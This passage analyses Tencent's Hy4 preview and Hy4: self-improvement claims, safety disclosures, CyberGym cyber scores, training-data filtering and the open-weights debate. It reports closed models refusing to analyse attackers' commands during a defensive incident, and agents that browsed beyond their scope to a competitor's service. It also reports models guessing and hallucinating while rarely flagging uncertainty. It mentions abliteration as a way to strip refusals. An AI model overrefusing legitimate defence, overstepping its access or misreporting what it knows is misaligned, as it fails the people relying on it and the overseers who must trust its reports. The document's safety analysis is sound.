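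字母榜 went further than Tencent, writing that the model was defining what it should be, and contrasted this with two rivals' approaches. Zhipu used AI to turn engineers' real work into training tasks for GLM-5.3, and a second AI first checked that each task had a solution. DeepSeek's agents add the tools they lack as they work, then remove them. However, proposing and testing changes doesn't mean that Hy4 preview chose what kind of model to become. Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters* also notes that the claim doesn't mean the model can redesign itself without human oversight.

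### What the 31.8% gain measures

Hy4 preview analyzed the software that serves it to users, looked for bottlenecks and made several rounds of changes. Afterwards, the system's throughput (the amount of work it completes in a given time) was 31.8% higher than the baseline. The gain was consistent across different text lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests.

Tencent names two kinds of change, one to operator fusion and the other to communication between chips. A chip normally reads numbers from memory, performs one operation and writes the result back before starting the next. Fusing two operations keeps the intermediate result on the chip, which avoids writing it to memory and reading it back. When a model is split across eight GPUs, the GPUs must exchange partial results many times for each token, and better software can reduce the time they spend waiting.

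The saving is valuable, especially for a company short of chips:

1 / 1.318 = 0.76

The optimisation reduces GPU time for the same work by 24%. It should not improve the model's answers, because a correct optimisation leaves the model's calculations essentially unchanged.

The difficulty of the work depends on the baseline. New models often start with untuned serving software, in which a competent engineer might quickly find a 30% gain. The same gain over a system that specialists had spent months optimising would be impressive. Tencent doesn't describe the baseline or how much its engineers helped.

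Faster serving could still help to train a better model indirectly. During reinforcement learning, the model has to generate a huge number of attempts. If that takes 70% of the time and the same software speeds it up by 31.8%, the whole process becomes:

1 / (0.3 + 0.7 / 1.318) = 1.20 times as fast

Tencent could use the time saved for more training. It has not said whether it did, or how much the model improved as a result.

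### Faster engineering or a more capable successor?

A loop is recursive in the important sense if each model makes the next one better at improving models. Suppose a model's work makes its successor 10% better at AI research, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to only about 20%. If k is 1.2, the gains are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and keep growing. Because k is the ratio between successive gains, a single gain, however large, isn't enough to estimate it.

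For serving software, k will probably fall below 1 fairly soon, because the chips have a maximum speed and each bottleneck can be removed only once. Gains from better training methods and data have no such obvious limit, so results in those areas would be most informative.

Tencent could test for the stronger effect by training two small successors with the same computing power and amount of human work, using Hy4 preview's proposals for only one of them. If that successor did better on new tests, Hy4 preview would have helped to make a more capable model. Tencent could then test whether the effect grows by giving Hy3, Hy4 preview and Hy4 the same research problems, harness and computing budget, and comparing the improvements they find. It would also need to publish the failures, because a model that makes 1,000 proposals may find a few good ones by luck.

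### Hyra 2.0 and Hy4's work on training

Tencent released Hyra 2.0 on 2 November, two days before Hy4. The first version mostly attacked individual problems. The second is meant to build scientific models, research workflows and software that later projects can reuse. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元发布AI科研系统Hyra 2.0* (2026) describes three layers of agents:

- Overall talks to human researchers and agrees the goals with them.
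- Mission stays with one research question and decides which approaches to pursue.
- Worker reads code, runs experiments and works out why they failed. It can also challenge Mission's decisions.

Hyra 2.0 keeps each project's current state, the agents' memories and a shared library called Books in separate stores. At the end of a project, it can save a useful method as a "skill" for later tasks. These skills could produce gains that build on each other even if the model itself never changes. People still help set the goals.

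With Hyra 2.0, Hy4 found bottlenecks in Tencent's pre-training software and raised training throughput by 20.1%, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026). At that rate, a 60-day training run would take about 50 days. This is closer to real self-improvement than the preview's serving gain, because faster training increases how much a future model can learn on the same chips.

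But Tencent measured the gain on a smaller internal model with the same architecture. A full-sized model runs on many more chips, which spend more of their time exchanging data, so the gain could be smaller. Even if the gain were just as large, 20% more training data usually improves a model only slightly.

Tencent also lists "model iteration", the work of improving a model from one version to the next, among the areas where Hy4 lags furthest behind the best closed models. A self-improvement loop depends on this ability more than any other. Hy4 came first among open models on TenureTrail, Tencent's internal test of 123 research tasks, but that broad science score doesn't measure whether Hy4 can improve its successor.

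### HyCell and HyPDE

Hy4 and Hyra 2.0 also developed two small scientific models, which Tencent has released for others to test. These models show that the system can complete a modelling project with a working result, though neither is a successor to Hy4.

HyCell represents individual biological cells as lists of numbers so that researchers can compare them. On seven collections of cells not used in its training, it performed about as well overall as Stack, a leading model about 14 times its size. It also had the highest average score for preserving biological information. HyCell has 16 million parameters, so it needs much less computing power to run than Stack.

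HyPDE predicts how physical systems, such as moving fluids, change over time. Tencent compared it with the leading model Walrus on 13 sets of simulation data:

| How far ahead | HyPDE had the lower error | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 9 of 13 | 27% |
| Steps 1–20 | 10 of 13 | 9% |
| Steps 21–60 | 8 of 13 | 58% |

The last column uses the same sign test as the engineering ratings. These counts don't show that HyPDE is generally better, though large differences in error could be stronger evidence. Matching a leading model would still be a good result for an automated system, but how good depends on how much of the work human researchers did. They may have chosen the architecture, the data and the model to beat, or Hyra may have chosen all three.

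## What is documented about safety and reliability

The model card and launch announcement for Hy4 preview contain no safety test results. Tencent announced safeguards and a system card for Hy4 in November, but they do nothing to prevent misuse of the preview, which anyone can still download. Tencent has published error rates for both models without explaining how it measured them.

### What came with the preview

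Neither Tencent's model card nor its Chinese launch announcement mentions safety tests. The card covers the preview's design, abilities, settings and licence. Its section on known limitations names two specific faults, overlong reasoning and excessive checking, neither of which concerns misuse. Users have since proposed additions to the model's Hugging Face page, but the visible ones are ability scores.

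Tencent may still have tested the preview privately. It put the model into its chatbot Yuanbao, and China has a safety standard, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that supports the registration, testing and evaluation of AI services that can influence public opinion. But a test of Yuanbao would cover the model together with Tencent's own filters, which don't come with the downloaded weights.

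When Tencent published Hy4's system card in November, it said it was continuing its practice of disclosing safety evaluations alongside its models, 凤凰网科技 reported. However, the preview's model card and launch announcement don't include safety evaluations.

### What a system card covers

A system card normally reports how a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, what the tests found and what the developer did about the risks. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the model far exceeded human experts on biology tests and was also strong in chemistry. Outside testers found that it was worse than a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. The card also reports that xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear risks.

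One of xAI's safeguards is a system prompt, instructions that the company adds to every conversation. This would not protect a downloaded model, because the person running it writes the system prompt. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model. Tencent can do all of this on its own services, but it cannot control copies of the preview on other people's servers.

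Safety tests of an open-weight model are most useful before release, while the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. Tencent published Hy4's weights and system card together on 20 November, 84 days after it released the preview's weights.

### The preview's score on CyberGym

The main evidence about the preview's potential for misuse is its score on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. CyberGym contains 1,507 real security flaws that 188 open-source projects have since fixed. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the old source code. It must produce an input, called a proof of concept, that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one.

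Tencent reported a score of 78.4% for the preview, or about 1,180 flaws if it attempted every one in the test. In April, Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it initially offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The comparison is rough because the companies may have used different harnesses and time limits. An outside run might also give the preview a lower score, as happened on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

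The benchmark gives the model a rough description of each flaw, whereas a real attacker often has to find an unknown flaw first. Crashing a program is also easier than taking control of it. The preview's score of 78.4% therefore does not mean that it could break into 78% of systems. Still, reproducing a flaw is an early step in many attacks and repairs, and the preview seems to be good at it. A model with this score should have come with tests of what it can do in the later stages of an attack and how readily it refuses to help.

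### Hy4's safeguards

Tencent restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to "defensive" material. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), it filtered out three kinds of content:

- exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a flaw
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code
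- penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

The remaining material trains the model to find flaws and help fix them. According to Tencent's announcement, this defensive training prioritizes proof-of-concept work, so Hy4 could still do well on CyberGym.

Moonshot AI had taken a similar step in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

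Filtering suits open weights better than training a model to refuse. The Decoder, as summarised in Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), pointed out that users can easily remove refusals with a technique called abliteration. The technique suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse, but it cannot add knowledge the model never learned. Tencent also released Hy4's base model, which has not had the post-training that would normally teach it to refuse, so filtering may be its only safeguard.

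Filtering has limits too. A strong coding model, like a strong programmer, can work out some of the missing material from general knowledge. An agent with internet access can look up the rest, and a user can train the model further on public security texts. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use reverse engineering to study malicious software and penetration tests to check their own systems.

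Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also wanted to reduce the risk of harmful biological research. The published accounts are much less specific about biology than about hacking, and they don't list which biological topics Tencent removed, if any.

### What Tencent's testers found

Tencent's Xuanwu and Keen security laboratories tested Hy4. The company's specialists found no sign that it increases the risk of people hacking software or getting around protections, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which summarized Reuters' reporting. Tests also indicated that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments significantly easier.

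These conclusions are given without numbers, and "raised" could mean several things. Hy4 might be no more dangerous than the preview, than other open models, or than a search engine. A comparison with the preview would be less reassuring, given the preview's score on CyberGym.

The system card is supposed to provide the details. It covers Tencent's evaluation methods, test results and known risks, but the news reports on its release give none of the results. A company deciding whether to rely on the card should check four things in it:

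- what the testers compared Hy4 with
- whether they also tested it after removing its refusals or training it further, as a determined attacker would
- whether they gave it tools and enough time to complete long tasks
- whether anyone outside Tencent repeated the tests.

A simple way to check the filtering would be to run the preview and Hy4 with the same harness on CyberGym and on tests of later attack stages. If Hy4 did worse than the preview at the later stages despite being better at programming, that would be strong evidence that the filtering worked. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, since Hy4's greater general ability could hide the filtering's effect.

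凤凰网科技's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026) reports the release of Hy4 flash's weights but does not mention a system card. Results for Hy4 may not apply to the smaller model, which has a different architecture.

No government institute, university or security company appears to have published a safety test of Hy4 preview or Hy4 by early December. Such organizations wouldn't need Tencent's permission to run one, and a government institute could easily afford the hardware.

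### The preview remains unprotected

None of the November safeguards carries over to the preview. Tencent applied the filtering while training Hy4, and the preview had finished training by August. Tencent has not disclosed whether it filtered the preview's data similarly. It is also unknown what its security experts contributed to that data.

凤凰网科技 still listed the preview among Tencent's open models on 20 November. Withdrawing the model now would have little effect, because people could keep sharing the copies they already have, as the Apache licence allows.

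Tencent could still test the preview and publish the results. Companies that use it would then know which extra controls they need, and security teams would know what attackers might do with it. The simplest precaution for a company is to move to Hy4, which is also the better model.

A company that runs either model as an agent must also control what the agent can reach on the internet. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents linked to Tencent Cloud, which it was using to test other companies' models, had unexpectedly looked up information on Amap, a service owned by its competitor Alibaba, while browsing the web. Tencent said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that an internal review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. It promised to restrict agents' internet access and monitor them more closely. People who download the weights have to set up such controls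 themselves.

### How often the models make things up

Tencent's reliability figures come from internal tests. The table includes the earlier figures for Hy3 for comparison.

| Tencent's measure | Preview version | Finished version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Hy3 | 12.5% | 5.4% | 57% |
| Hallucination rate, Hy4 | 12.95% | 7.2% | 44% |
| Errors from unsupported assumptions, Hy4 | 23.1% | 5.6% | 76% |

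If Tencent used the same test throughout, Hy4 preview hallucinated 2.4 times as often as Hy3, the model it replaced, and even the finished Hy4 hallucinates slightly more often than Hy3. But Tencent may have made the test harder between July and November. It could settle the question by publishing Hy3's score on the newer test.

The announcement doesn't give the number of questions, the subjects or who judged the answers, and it doesn't make clear what the percentages are out of. The preview's rate of unsupported assumptions is nearly twice its hallucination rate. Since an unsupported assumption sounds like a kind of hallucination, the two figures must come from different sets of tasks, or Tencent must define the two errors as separate categories.

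Tencent attributes both figures to training Hy4 to search for current information, combine sources and check that they agree. If the model could search during the tests, people who use it without a search tool should expect more errors.

This could partly explain why Hy4 looks so much worse in Artificial Analysis' test, where it guessed 89% of the time when it didn't know the answer. The two kinds of percentage also measure different things. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers and guesses in 89% of the remaining cases:

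10% × 0.89 = 8.9% wrong answers overall

A model can therefore have a low overall error rate and still almost never indicate when it lacks an answer, so its wrong answers will look just like its right ones to a user.

Hy4 seems to report its failures much more reliably in mathematical proofs. Tencent published results for 140 open mathematical problems on 4 December, according to 凤凰网科技. Hy4 solved 26.4% of them in a single attempt. Of the answers it presented as solutions, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it failed to solve a problem, its answer stated that the proof was incomplete 95.7% of the time.

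These figures fit together. If they all describe the same attempts, 100 attempts produce:

26.4 / (1 − 0.095) = 29.2 claimed solutions, of which 2.8 are wrong

2.8 / 73.6 failed attempts = 3.8%

Hy4 would then wrongly claim success in 3.8% of its failures, close to the 4.3% in which it didn't admit that the proof was incomplete. One of the problems, which had been open for 65 years, is whether X-ray measurements from two points are enough to identify a convex shape. Hy4 admitted failure in seven of its eight attempts and found a complete solution in the other, constructing two different shapes with identical measurements.

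Tencent has published the model's full reasoning for the 52 problems it solved, so mathematicians can check those proofs. Measuring Hy4's honesty independently would also require its failed attempts. The results apply only to Hy4, and honesty about proofs evidently doesn't guarantee honesty about facts. The model can check its own proof for gaps, but it has no similar way to check a date it only partly recalls.

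### The argument over releasing weights

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, favours a mix of open and closed models, arguing that it lets more people use AI for defence. He cites a cyberattack on Hugging Face. By his account, closed American models such as Claude refused to analyse the attackers' commands because of their safety filters. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to interpret its logs instead. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) also uses the attack to argue that closed models are not inherently safer.

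Moonshot AI argues that open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A hospital or a small public agency could do this without sending its code to another company.

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights however they like, including for cyberattacks. The developer can't see the attack or cut off the attacker, and any refusals it trained into the model are easy to remove. The preview's hardware needs would stop many amateurs, but not a well-funded criminal group.

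The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that the weights must be public, because a closed provider could give verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But arranging this would take time, and some victims would not want to share their logs with the provider during an attack. Hy4's filtering complicates Yao's argument, since a model that knows less about attack techniques may be worse at interpreting them.

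Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Hy4 would probably meet that standard too, because Tencent admits that the model lags well behind the best closed models. But an open model can add to the danger without being the most capable, because an attacker may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one whose provider may report or block suspicious use.

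The case for openness is weaker in biology. Yao himself says attack and defence are harder to separate there than in cybersecurity, and he urges the whole industry to be cautious. A software company can also send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. It therefore seems reasonable to expect stronger evidence of safety before a developer releases weights that could help with dangerous biology. Tencent's brief conclusion about Hy4 doesn't provide that evidence.

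Beijing has not settled the question either. Webster notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for China both to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable. Policy analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that month that tighter rules could be imminent. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find security flaws. If the final rules treat a downloadable model as such a tool, they could limit Tencent's future releases but could not recall copies of the preview already abroad.
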